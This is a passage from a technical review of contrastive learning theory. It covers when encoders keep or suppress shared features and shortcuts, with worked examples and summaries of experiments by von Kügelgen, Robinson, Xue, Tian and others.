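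The experiments support the framework mainly where the views suit it. In one, the second view of a handwritten character was the same character drawn by a different person, so the two views did not share a drawing style. That pairing requires knowing which drawings show the same character, which is close to having labels. In another, the views were photographs and captions. Adding a term that discards unshared information improved the results there too, but the results depended heavily on the term's weight.

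Tosh and colleagues ask a more practical question, namely how well a linear predictor can do with the representation. Let $\varepsilon_X$ be the average squared difference between the best prediction of $Y$ from view $X$ alone and the best prediction from both views, and let $\varepsilon_Z$ be the same for the other view, $Z$. (Here $Z$ is a view, not a representation.) Consider a roundabout strategy: use $X$ to infer what $Z$ probably looks like, then predict $Y$ from that. They prove that its squared distance from the best prediction is at most

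$$\varepsilon_X + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_X\varepsilon_Z} + \varepsilon_Z = \left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_X}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_Z}\right)^2$$

If both gaps are 0.01, the bound is 0.04. Contrastive training learns how $X$ and $Z$ are related, which this strategy requires. Tosh and colleagues represent $X$ by its scores against a random sample from the other view. They show that some linear function of those scores does nearly as well as the strategy, with an extra error that shrinks as the sample grows.

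In practice people train encoders directly and never reach the optimum exactly. The bound on the extra error is then proportional to the gap between the loss and its optimum, multiplied by $(1+g_{\max})^4$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest value of the ratio $p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z))$. If each view identifies its partner among 1,000 equally likely ones, $g_{\max}$ is 1,000 and the multiplier is about $10^{12}$. The bound can therefore be too large to guarantee anything even when the loss is close to its optimum, which is compatible with the proofs in the next section that useful features can be lost.

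The guarantee also concerns keeping information that helps predict $Y$ on data like the training data. If a shortcut helps with that prediction, the near-optimal predictor will use it.

### Recovering what stays constant

A separate line of work asks whether an encoder can recover the factors that generated the data. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, assume that every image comes from content factors $c$, which augmentation never changes, and style factors $s$, which it sometimes changes. The two views are $f(c,s)$ and $f(c,\tilde{s})$, where $f$ is the process that turns factors into an image. They prove that an encoder $g$ with as many outputs as there are content factors recovers the content, all of it and nothing else, if it minimises

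$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the vectors of two views. The second, the entropy $H$, rewards vectors that spread out over the available space. Contrastive training with InfoNCE approaches an objective of this form as the number of negatives grows.

The proof first constructs an encoder that uses only the content and spreads its outputs evenly. This encoder has zero distance between views and the highest possible entropy, so any other minimiser must match it on both. A minimiser's output therefore cannot depend on any style factor, because augmentation would change that factor in some pairs and the distance would no longer be zero. A minimiser also cannot merge different contents, because its outputs would no longer be evenly spread.

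This result is stronger than the one from mutual information, which allowed the encoder to store a watermark. The distance term accounts for the difference, because any dependence on something that varies between views pushes their vectors apart. But the proof covers only the vectors that the loss compares. SimCLR users discard the projection head and keep the layer before it, which may still hold information that those vectors lack.

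The theorem makes demanding assumptions. It requires that the factors are continuous and can be reconstructed exactly from the image, that every style factor has some chance of changing, and that every combination of content and style is possible. The last assumption rules out a shortcut that coincides perfectly with the content. The theorem also defines "content" as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, which can include unwanted features.

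Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed how much this matters using computer-generated scenes, each with one of seven objects under a coloured spotlight and against a coloured background. They trained encoders with different augmentations and tested what the representations contained. They also made pairs by changing the scene itself, which is closer to what the theorem assumes. In the table, the object column is the accuracy of a linear probe (guessing would give about 0.14). The background column is $R^2$, the share of the variation in background colour that one can predict from the representation.

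| How the views differ | Object | Background colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Object and spotlight moved in the scene | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Object and spotlight moved, all colours changed | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The encoder keeps background colour only when the views share it, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also predicts that the encoder will keep the object, which stays constant under cropping, but the encoder trained on small crops alone learned nothing usable about it. The crops cannot have hidden the object, because adding colour distortion to the same kind of crops gave perfect accuracy. Training therefore did not reach the ideal solution, and the next section discusses why.

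*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to pairs such as images and text, where each kind of data has its own encoder and its own private factors. Under similar assumptions, the encoders again recover exactly the factors that are constant across a pair. In simulations, a regression from the encoders' outputs predicted the shared factors with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 and the private ones with an $R^2$ of 0.00. Factors that varied between the two halves of a pair were also unpredictable, except when they depended on the shared factors or on one another. In those cases $R^2$ reached 0.89, mostly because they could be guessed from the shared factors.

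Daunhawer and colleagues then paired generated scenes with sentences that gave an object's shape, position and approximate colour. The encoders kept shape and position, and mostly discarded the background colour, the object's rotation and the position of the spotlight, which the sentences never mentioned. They discarded these at every representation size tried, but needed at least three or four dimensions to keep shape and position well. With crops as the views, background colour had been the only factor an encoder learned perfectly, so captions can remove information that cropping leaves in. However, the text encoder kept some information about phrasing, which only the text contained, and a classifier could identify which of five phrasings a sentence used with 48% to 80% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being a discrete factor, which the theorem does not allow. Given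 enough dimensions, the encoders also kept the object's colour, which the sentences described unreliably. The researchers conclude that without a limit on representation size, contrastive training can encode any factor the views share, even loosely.

However, this theorem does not directly cover shortcuts, because it assumes that the private factors are independent of the content, and shortcuts correlate with the content.

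### Hospital tags and radiology reports

To see the effect of correlation, suppose two hospitals each supply half of a set of chest X-rays and put different metal tags on them. Pneumonia is present in 30% of the X-rays from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B, so in 20% overall. Each X-ray comes with a report that states only whether the patient has pneumonia, and an encoder learns to match X-rays with reports.

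Since the report contains one yes-or-no fact, its entropy is that of a 20% chance, 0.722 bits. For someone who knows the hospital, the remaining uncertainty is 0.881 bits at hospital A and 0.469 bits at hospital B, or 0.675 on average. The tag therefore carries

$$0.722 - 0.675 = 0.047 \text{ bits}$$

about the report. This is not zero, so an encoder that knew only the tag would match slightly better than chance. But all of it comes through the disease. Among patients with pneumonia, the reports from both hospitals are identical, and likewise among patients without it. An encoder that already represents the disease has nothing to gain from the tag.

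This depends on the disease being easy to see. Suppose the only visible sign is a shadow, which appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. The shadow provides 0.182 bits of information about the report, and the tag now adds another 0.035 bits. A patient whose X-ray shows a shadow has a 63% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and a 31% chance at hospital B, so the tag helps to settle doubtful cases. If nothing in the image revealed the disease, the tag would add its full 0.047 bits.

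Or suppose that the disease is perfectly visible but each hospital has its own report template. The report now reveals the hospital as well as the diagnosis, and the tag helps to find it:

| Situation | Information from the visible signs of disease | Information added by the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease clearly visible | 0.722 bits | 0 bits |
| Visible sign only 80% reliable | 0.182 bits | 0.035 bits |
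| Disease not visible | 0 bits | 0.047 bits |
| Disease clearly visible, separate templates | 0.722 bits | 0.953 bits |

With separate templates, the tag alone provides 1 bit of information about the report, more than the disease does. An encoder that can keep only one of them would do better to keep the tag. The 0.953 bits are the quantity $I(X;S \mid T)$ in the theorem of Tsai and colleagues, which measures the shared information that the diagnosis does not require.

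The unreliable shadow is a more awkward case for the theory, because no assumption about the reports has failed. They still mention only the disease. The tag is evidence about the disease in the training data, so a sufficient representation has to keep it. It becomes harmful only when the encoder moves to hospitals where the tags go with different rates of pneumonia, and the definition of sufficiency makes no reference to such a move. Multi-view training can remove a shortcut that is redundant given the content. It can't be expected to remove one that makes up for content the encoder cannot see. (Results on real chest X-rays come in a later section.)

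### When captions mention the shortcut too

Many captions do mention the shortcut. "A brown cow on grass" names the background as well as the animal, so grass appears in both views, and nothing above implies that an encoder would drop it. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that training on captions can still make predictions depend less on the shortcut.

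Xue and colleagues start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without any labelled examples by comparing it with a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. These zero-shot classifiers lose less accuracy on unusual images than supervised classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary ones. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's representations with labels, known as linear probing, shrinks this advantage. Xue and colleagues therefore compare zero-shot classification with supervised learning, and their results do not apply to linear probes.

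They analyse linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss. If $z$ lists the features of an image and $z'$ those of a caption, the trained encoders give the two a similarity of roughly

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}\, z_i\, z'_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance in the training data between feature $i$ of the images and feature $j$ of the captions. A feature thus gets more weight if it varies a lot and the captions report its variation.

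Cows vary more than grass does. In the model, the cow feature is spread around +1 for cows and −1 for the other class, with variance $\sigma^2$. The grass feature is always close to +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label with probability $p$, which is nearly 1 in training. An image's score for "cow" is then about

$$(1+\sigma^2)\, z_{\text{cow}} + (2p-1)\, z_{\text{grass}}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, the cow feature has a weight of 2 and the grass feature a weight of just under 1. For a cow on sand, where the grass feature is −1, the score is positive when the cow feature exceeds about 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. A supervised classifier relies more on the steadier feature, so it is right in at most a third of such cases, according to an earlier theorem that Xue and colleagues apply to the same data. If grass and cows become unrelated, zero-shot accuracy is at least 81%, compared with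 at most 67% for the supervised classifier and about 85% for the best possible classifier.

Intuitively, a supervised network only has to separate cows from other things, and it can do that well using grass. A contrastive encoder also has to match each cow picture with its own caption rather than another cow picture's. Both pictures have grass, so the encoder needs the details of the cow to tell them apart. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting. It works only if the captions describe those details. When every caption just says "cow", the same formula gives 50% accuracy for cows on sand, which is no better than guessing, and describing the grass in more detail doesn't change that.

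Their other mechanism involves information from other classes. If every picture in the "tree" class has green leaves, a supervised network cannot separate trees from greenness. But pictures of wolves may have bare trees in the background, and captions that mention them show that a tree need not be green. Xue and colleagues prove that in a model of this situation, zero-shot accuracy can reach 100% while supervised accuracy stays near 50%. The conditions are severe, however. In their example for supervised learning, the shortcut is ten times as strong as the real feature, and features appear at a third of their normal strength outside their own class. With those values, their condition for 100% accuracy requires about 3,600 classes, with captions that mention everything. If captions mention each incidental feature only half the time, the required number doubles. With fewer classes than required,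 accuracy is at most 50%.

The first test of the theory used handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the training images, 99.5% of the low digits had blue backgrounds and 99.5% of the high digits had red ones. Each image was paired with two numbers instead of a caption, the first for the digit and the second for the background. When the first number identified the exact digit, contrastive training was more robust to random backgrounds than supervised training. When it identified only the group, robustness fell sharply. Having the second number identify the exact shade of the background had little effect, as the theory predicts.

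The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using two collections of captioned photographs, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. When compared at the same accuracy on ordinary images, contrastive training was more accurate on the altered images than supervised training. But contrastive training reached lower accuracy on ordinary images, so the two methods ended up with similar accuracy on the altered ones. Replacing the captions with bare labels reduced the robustness. Removing the comparisons between pictures of the same class also reduced it in a separate experiment with encoders trained from scratch, but had no evident effect in the small networks.

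## The case that contrastive training stops at the easiest shared feature

The theorems about recovering content describe encoders at the exact minimum of their loss. Training may not reach that minimum. For example, the encoder that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained on small crops learned the background colour but not the object. Critics of contrastive training expect this outcome because an encoder needs only enough shared information to tell a view's true partner from the other candidates. Once an easy feature supplies that information, learning a harder one lowers the loss very little.

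### Equally good encoders that keep different features

Robinson and colleagues model each item as a list of independent features $z^1, \dots, z^n$. Each feature is a point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with all points equally likely, and the encoder's output is a point on the same sphere. They let the number of negatives grow without limit. After subtracting constants, InfoNCE becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

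where $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one item and $x^-$ is a view of another. The first term is zero if both views of every item get the same vector. The second is lowest when the outputs cover the sphere evenly, and only then.

Proposition 1 concerns any one feature $j$. There is an encoder $f_{\text{supp}}$ that suppresses it, in the strict sense defined earlier, and an encoder $f_{\text{disc}}$ that distinguishes it, so that items with different values of $j$ never get the same output. Both reach the minimum:

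$$\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{supp}}) = \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{disc}}) = \min_f \mathcal{L}(f)$$

For each feature $k$, the proof uses an encoder $f_k$ that outputs only that feature. Two views of an item share feature $k$, so the first term of the loss is zero. Feature $k$ is spread evenly over the sphere, so the second term is as low as it can be. Every $f_k$ is therefore optimal. The encoder $f_j$ distinguishes feature $j$, and each of the others suppresses it because the features are independent.

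With $d=2$, the sphere is a circle and each feature is an angle, for example hue and orientation. An encoder that outputs either angle is optimal. An encoder that outputs their sum is also optimal, because the sums cover the circle evenly too, but the sum alone contains no information about either feature.

Proposition 1 shows that an encoder can suppress features and still be optimal, which answers the objection that suppression only happens when training stops too early. But it doesn't show that training produces such encoders. It also treats all features alike, so an encoder that keeps only the hardest feature is as optimal as one that keeps only the easiest. The claim that training leads encoders to keep the easy features therefore needs a separate argument.

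The meaning of "suppression" also varies between papers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, define it by how well a linear predictor can recover a target $h$ from the representation:

$$e(f) = \inf_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(X) - a^\top (f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X))\right)^2\right]$$

where $h$ has mean zero. A representation suppresses the target if this error is above zero. A feature that is fully present, but in a form that no linear predictor can read exactly, counts as suppressed under this definition and not under the one in Proposition 1.

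### Features held constant within a batch

Proposition 2 is about which negatives the encoder sees. Suppose that an anchor, its partner and all its negatives share the same values of some set of features $S$, though those values may change from one anchor to the next. The second term of the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau} \,\middle|\, z_-^S = z_+^S\right]$$

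where $z_+^S$ and $z_-^S$ are the values of those features in the partner and in the negative. Every encoder that minimises the resulting loss suppresses $S$. This is stronger than Proposition 1, since it covers all the minimisers.

Suppose again that items differ in hue and orientation, and that each batch contains a single hue. The loss on each batch is lowest when the outputs cover the whole circle evenly. One encoder can achieve this for every hue, for example by outputting the orientation, so every encoder that minimises the loss must achieve it too. The outputs then have the same distribution for red items as for blue ones, so they contain no information about hue.

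Drawing each batch of chest X-rays from a single hospital could remove a known shortcut, because that hospital's metal tag would not help with matching. The same mechanism can also remove useful features. Robinson and colleagues use it to explain the effect of concentrating training on hard negatives, through either a low temperature or deliberate selection. The hardest negatives for an encoder are those that resemble the anchor in the features it already uses. Training on them pushes the encoder towards other features, but a strong enough focus on them suppresses the original ones. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that match sounds with text, that the make-up of a batch determines which attribute the model learns as well as how efficiently it learns.

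### How much a random code leaves to learn

Both propositions assume unlimited negatives. With a finite number, an easy feature alone can bring the loss close to its minimum, even if the encoder has ample capacity to represent other features.

Suppose that both views of every item carry the same random code of $b$ bits, such as a watermark, and that the encoder reads only this code. Ideally, it gives the same score to every candidate with the right code and a far lower score to all the rest. If $M$ of the negatives happen to carry the anchor's code, the partner gets a probability of $1/(1+M)$ and the loss is $\log(1+M)$. With 1,024 candidates, $M$ follows a binomial distribution with 1,023 trials and success probability $2^{-b}$. The expected loss is then:

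| Length of the code | Expected loss (nats) | Share of the guessing loss removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No code (guessing) | 6.93 | 0% |
| 5 bits | 3.48 | 50% |
| 8 bits | 1.52 | 78% |
| 10 bits | 0.57 | 92% |
| 15 bits | 0.02 | 99.7% |
| 20 bits | 0.0007 | 99.99% |

What remains is all that any other feature can contribute. The training signal fades along with it. If $v$ is the anchor's vector, $v^+$ the partner's and $p$ the probability that the model assigns to the partner, the gradient of the loss is

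$$\nabla_{v^+}\ell = (p-1)\,\frac{v}{\tau}$$

which vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. With a 20-bit code, only about one anchor in a thousand has a negative with the same code. The other anchors teach the encoder almost nothing about what the picture shows.

A 10-bit code is less decisive because about 63% of anchors have at least one negative with the same code. The encoder can identify those anchors' partners reliably only by learning something else. More candidates also make the code less decisive. With the 16,383 that SimCLR's largest batch provides, a 10-bit code leaves 2.80 of 9.70 nats. The calculation also assumes that the encoder learns the code first. If it had first learned to recognise items by their content, the code would add little.

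The table assumes unbounded similarity scores, but SimCLR's lie between −1 and 1, so the wrong candidates always keep some weight. This raises the loss without increasing how much other features can reduce it. Suppose the encoder has enough output dimensions to place the 1,024 codes at nearly equal angles. At a temperature of 0.1, an encoder that reads only the 10-bit code has a loss of about 0.60, and one that identifies every item has a loss of about 0.05. The gap is slightly smaller than the 0.57 in the table. At a temperature of 0.5, both losses are about 4.94 and the gap is below 0.01.

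### Which solution training reaches

If several encoders reach the same loss, the training algorithm determines which one people get. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, study this with a linear encoder $f(x)=Wx+b$ that has $p$ outputs, and with a simplified contrastive loss:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

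Their data have $K$ features. Each image has a class feature of strength $\phi_1$ (dog or cat), a subclass feature of strength $\phi_2$ (fluffy or not) and one of $K-2$ irrelevant features, such as a background of grass or forest. An irrelevant feature appears in only one image out of $K-2$, which reduces its variance over the whole dataset. The theorem compares the entries of the list

$$1,\;\; \phi_1^2,\;\; \phi_2^2,\;\; \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\;\; \dots,\;\; \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

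Each entry after the first is the variance of one feature. The list has $K+1$ entries because representing all $K$ features takes $K+1$ output dimensions.

Theorem 5.1 covers encoders with too few outputs, $p \le K$. If $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries, then with high probability some encoder that minimises the loss still learns the class feature. But the minimum-norm solution, the minimiser with the smallest weights, does not learn it at all. It maps the direction of the class feature, $v_1$, to zero ($Wv_1 = 0$).

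For example, suppose two irrelevant features each have a variance of 0.9, fluffiness has a variance of 0.8 and class has a variance of 0.5. An encoder with four outputs only has room for the entries 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so the minimum-norm solution doesn't separate dogs from cats. If the class variance rises to 0.85, the solution keeps class and, by the same reasoning, drops fluffiness. An encoder with five outputs has room for all five entries.

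An "easy" feature in this theorem is one that varies a lot between images and so helps to tell them apart. Hermann and Lampinen instead meant one that can be read from the network before training. Preferring features that vary more doesn't always favour the shortcut. In the earlier analysis of cows and grass, which has the same first author, it favoured the cow because cows varied more than grass.

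The theorem depends on training finding the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent favours simple solutions in some settings, and it behaved as the theorem predicts in Xue and colleagues' simulations. Whether it generally does so for contrastive losses is unknown. Xue and colleagues say that researchers have not reached a consensus even on the related problem of matrix factorisation.

A larger encoder output can prevent suppression caused by too few dimensions, but suppression has other causes too. Theorem 5.4 in the same paper describes data with so many irrelevant features that each image has a different one, such as handwritten digits each placed on a different photograph. If augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature and leaves the irrelevant one intact, the minimum-norm solution drops the class feature no matter how many outputs the encoder has.

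*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to doubt that having enough output dimensions is sufficient. An encoder with few outputs has to discard information. Appending zeros to the output vectors of the best such encoder leaves their similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient in the added dimensions is zero because every vector is zero there. Under a condition on the curvature of the loss, the paper proves that the padded encoder is at either a saddle point or a local minimum of the larger problem. It also calculates that the lowest achievable loss barely falls beyond about 200 dimensions, so there is little to gain from using more.

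Gradient descent can get stuck at this point if it is a local minimum, but if it is a saddle point, small random disturbances are usually enough to find a direction that lowers the loss. In at least one simple case it is a saddle point. If the outputs cover a circle evenly and the encoder gains a third dimension, moving a random half of the items slightly up and the other half slightly down lowers the loss. The result therefore shows that training could be slow to use extra dimensions, but not that it gets stuck.

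### Several captions for one image

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) study images with several captions that mention different things. In their example, one caption is "a couple of boats and a red car" and the other says the car is on a street but doesn't give its colour. Let $S$ be the information that the image shares with both captions (boats and a car), $C_A$ what it shares only with the first (red) and $C_B$ what it shares only with the second (the street). They call a representation task-optimal if it keeps all three.

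Their Theorem 1 states that InfoNCE yields image representations that are minimal sufficient for a single caption, and that these are never task-optimal. When training pairs the image with the first caption, the argument runs, the encoder suppresses the street. The proof compares a task-optimal representation $z^*$ with a representation $z_A$ that is minimal sufficient for the first caption $A$:

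$$I(z^*;A,B) = C_A + C_B + S \;>\; C_A + S = I(z_A;A)$$

The inequality is true but doesn't distinguish the two representations, because its left side measures information about both captions and its right side measures information about only one. A task-optimal representation also has $I(z^*;A) = C_A+S$, so substituting it for $z_A$ would leave the right side unchanged. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the premise that contrastive training produces minimal representations.

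Bleeker and colleagues take this premise from earlier work, which argues that an image representation ends up approximately minimal because all its supervision comes from the caption. They acknowledge that the loss has no explicit constraint to compress information, and *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) makes the same point about InfoNCE. Federici and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier multi-view methods, and their experiment with handwritten digits supports it.

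Even a minimal representation could still include the street. Training pairs each image with all of its captions in turn, and the image encoder receives no input indicating which caption comes next, so its representation has to work for any of them.

Suppose that cars are red or blue and stand on a street or a quay, with all four combinations equally common. Each caption names either the colour or the place, chosen at random. The caption then has four equally likely values, an uncertainty of 2 bits. Knowing both the colour and the place leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because the caption could name either. Knowing only the colour leaves 1.5 bits. An image representation that keeps both facts therefore carries 1 bit of information about the caption, while one that keeps only the colour carries 0.5 bits, so InfoNCE favours keeping both.

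The same paper contains a better argument for its conclusion. An image can't match all of its captions perfectly if the captions' vectors also encode what is unique to each. The text encoder can improve the match by dropping those details. But the match doesn't have to be perfect. In the example, the vectors for "red" and "street" can lie at right angles, with the image's vector halfway between them. The image then has a similarity of 0.71 to each of its own captions and −0.71 to the two others, which is enough to rule the others out at a low temperature.

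Only experiments can show whether real encoders learn such an arrangement, and Bleeker and colleagues say it remains unclear how much caption-specific information their models capture. The case is clearer for details that no caption mentions. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves that, in a linear model, alignment loses information found in only one modality, even when the later task needs it. The paper does not establish whether alignment also favours simple features over complex ones.

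### Why the recovery theorems can also be true

Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss while discarding most of the content the two views share. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that any encoder minimising a closely related loss recovers all of that content. Both losses require the encoder to map the two views to the same vector and spread its outputs evenly, but the theorems differ in how many output dimensions they allow the encoder.

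In the recovery theorem, the encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. If a smooth encoder ignored one of three factors, it would have two numbers with which to cover a three-dimensional space, and most of that space would stay empty. Even coverage therefore forces every factor in. In Proposition 1, each feature has as many dimensions as the output sphere, so a single feature already fills it and a second adds nothing. If the encoder for hue and orientation had a two-dimensional output instead of a circle, hue alone could no longer cover it. (The encoder has to be smooth, because a sufficiently irregular function can spread one number evenly over a square.)

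Nobody knows how many content factors a photograph has. In their experiments with rendered scenes, von Kügelgen and colleagues set the output to eight dimensions and found that other sizes mostly gave similar results. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) shows that the output size doesn't have to match the number of shared factors exactly if training also adjusts the temperature, as CLIP's does. If some pair of encoders can align the two modalities perfectly while keeping all the information they share, every minimiser of the loss has as many effective dimensions as there are shared factors. The output can then have more dimensions than there are shared factors, but it still can't have fewer.

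The recovery theorem also requires that content stays exactly the same between views. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that real augmentations change every factor to some degree. They model the partner's factors $z^+$ by

$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto e^{-(z^+-z)^\top \Lambda (z^+-z)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix, and a larger entry means that the factor changes less between views. In one simulation they used ten factors and an encoder with ten outputs, and let five of the factors change more than the other five. An encoder trained with InfoNCE kept nothing that a linear regression could use to predict the five less stable factors ($R^2$ of about 0), although both views carried information about them and the output had room for all ten. In this setting, the features that survive are the ones that change least between views.

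These differences help explain why the encoder learned background colour and not the object. Background colour is a single number and can't fill eight output dimensions, so by the theorem an encoder that also represented the object would have had a lower loss. But an encoder that can tell 1,000 background colours apart already has the equivalent of a 10-bit code, and adding the object may have lowered the loss only slightly. Small crops also change the visible part of the object much more than the background colour. Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that allows factors to change by different amounts. Accuracy at identifying the object rose from 0.14, which is chance level, to 0.37, so unequal change between views probably explains only part of the failure.

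## The case that the choice of views and data decides, not the objective

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments with rendered scenes, whether the encoder captured the background colour or the object depended on how the two views differed, even though the loss stayed the same. A third position in the debate treats this as the main lesson. A contrastive objective keeps what the two views share, so the choice of views and corpus determines the shortcuts, whatever the loss.

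### The InfoMin principle

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, turned this idea into a rule for choosing views, the InfoMin principle. Good views share everything the later task needs and as little else as possible. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the best views solve

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

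The constraint means that each view alone reveals as much about the label as the whole image does. It also sets a lower limit on the shared information. Since $v_1$ already contains everything the image reveals about the label,

$$I(v_1;v_2) = I(v_2;y) + I(v_1;v_2 \mid y) \ge I(x;y)$$

The views reach this limit when they share only the label. Photographs of two different dogs come close, but finding such pairs requires labels.

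Suppose again that objects come in eight colours and eight shapes, all equally common, and that the task is to name the shape, which takes 3 bits. Views that share both attributes share 6 bits, and the 3 bits of colour are what Tian and colleagues call excess noise. Views that share only the shape are at the "sweet spot" because they share exactly the 3 bits the task needs. If an augmentation makes some shapes indistinguishable, these views share less than 3 bits and the encoder misses information the task needs. But views that share only the colour also share exactly 3 bits, and they are useless for naming the shape. The amount of shared information can't identify good views by itself, so the constraint about the label is needed to rule out views like these.

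That constraint concerns the label as it appears in the training data, so a shortcut that perfectly predicts the label there can satisfy it. If half the birds in a dataset are waterbirds, and all the waterbirds and no other birds appear on water, two views that show only the type of background satisfy the constraint and share the minimum of 1 bit. They would be ideal under the principle. Choosing views well therefore requires a dataset in which the shortcut sometimes fails. The proof also assumes minimal sufficient encoders, which contrastive training does not guarantee.

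### Accuracy against shared information

Tian and colleagues tested the principle by changing one property of the views at a time. They estimated the shared information with InfoNCE and measured accuracy with a linear probe. The principle predicts an inverted U. As the views share less information, accuracy first rises because they lose irrelevant information, then falls because they lose information the task requires.

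Several experiments gave this curve. When the views were two 64-pixel patches of one photograph, accuracy peaked at an offset of 128 pixels in each direction, in a range of 64 to 384. For colour distortion on ImageNet, it peaked at strength 1.0, the value SimCLR uses, in a range of 0.125 to 2.5. For crops, the best minimum area was 20% of the picture, and the 8% minimum common in supervised training could lower accuracy by more than a percentage point.

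Another experiment separated the amount of shared information from its kind. One view was a blurred picture and the other was the fine detail that the blur removed. The estimated shared information was highest at a blur width of 0.7. Widening the blur from there reduced the shared information, while accuracy rose until the width reached 1.0 and then fell. Narrowing the blur also reduced the shared information, but accuracy only fell. As with colour and shape, two pairs of views can share the same amount of information but differ in usefulness.

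Tian and colleagues followed this principle in combining stronger augmentations and reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with a network of the same size. MoCo v2, another contrastive method, reached 71.1% with equally long training, so the augmentations probably account for only part of the gain over SimCLR.

Finding how much information two views should share for the best accuracy takes labelled data. Tian and colleagues also trained a network to recombine an image's colour channels into two views that share as little information as possible. Without labels, this raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.4% when the network started from red, green and blue channels, with large variation between runs. It lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3% when the network started from channels that already separate brightness from colour. The network usually removed too much of the shared information.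 When 5,000 labelled images were used to help preserve the information about the labels, accuracy reached 86.0% from the red, green and blue channels and 87.0% from the others.

### Moving digits on a background

To control what the views share, Tian and colleagues made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. One view was the first ten frames, and the other was a single later frame, altered to match the video only in chosen respects. The table gives the errors of linear probes on the frozen encoder. Random guessing would have an error of about 90% for both the digit and the background's class.

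| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

The first three rows support the third position well. With the same objective and network, the encoder did best on whichever feature the views shared. The last three rows support the critics of contrastive training equally well. When the views shared both the digit and the background, the encoder learned almost nothing usable about the digit. Each item had only 127 negatives, so recognising the background photograph was presumably enough to find the partner. The digit likewise suppressed learning of the position. The features the views share seem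 to limit what the encoder learns, but it does not necessarily learn all of them.

### The right views depend on the task

The main objection to choosing the views is that the later task is often unknown when training starts. Colour distortion removes a shortcut for recognising objects, but it also removes the signal needed to distinguish two flower species that differ mainly in colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that every augmentation helps some tasks and hurts others in this way. They tested this by training MoCo with rotation as an augmentation on 100 ImageNet classes. One linear probe identified the object, and another identified which of four angles the image had been rotated by, a task on which guessing would be 25% accurate.

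| Training | Angle | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Each view rotated independently | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Leave-one-out method | 65.2% | 80.2% |

The second row shows the expected drop in accuracy on the angle when the angle is useless for matching. The third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that encoders keep whatever the views share, because both views had the same angle and accuracy on it barely recovered.

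Xiao and colleagues' remedy is the leave-one-out method in the last row, which gives the encoder several output heads. One head treats all views of a picture as matching. Each of the others is assigned one augmentation and treats two views as matching only if that augmentation had the same setting in both. The colour head, for instance, has to distinguish a reddened copy of a photograph from a bluish one. Because all the heads share one encoder, the encoder has to keep information about colour and angle.

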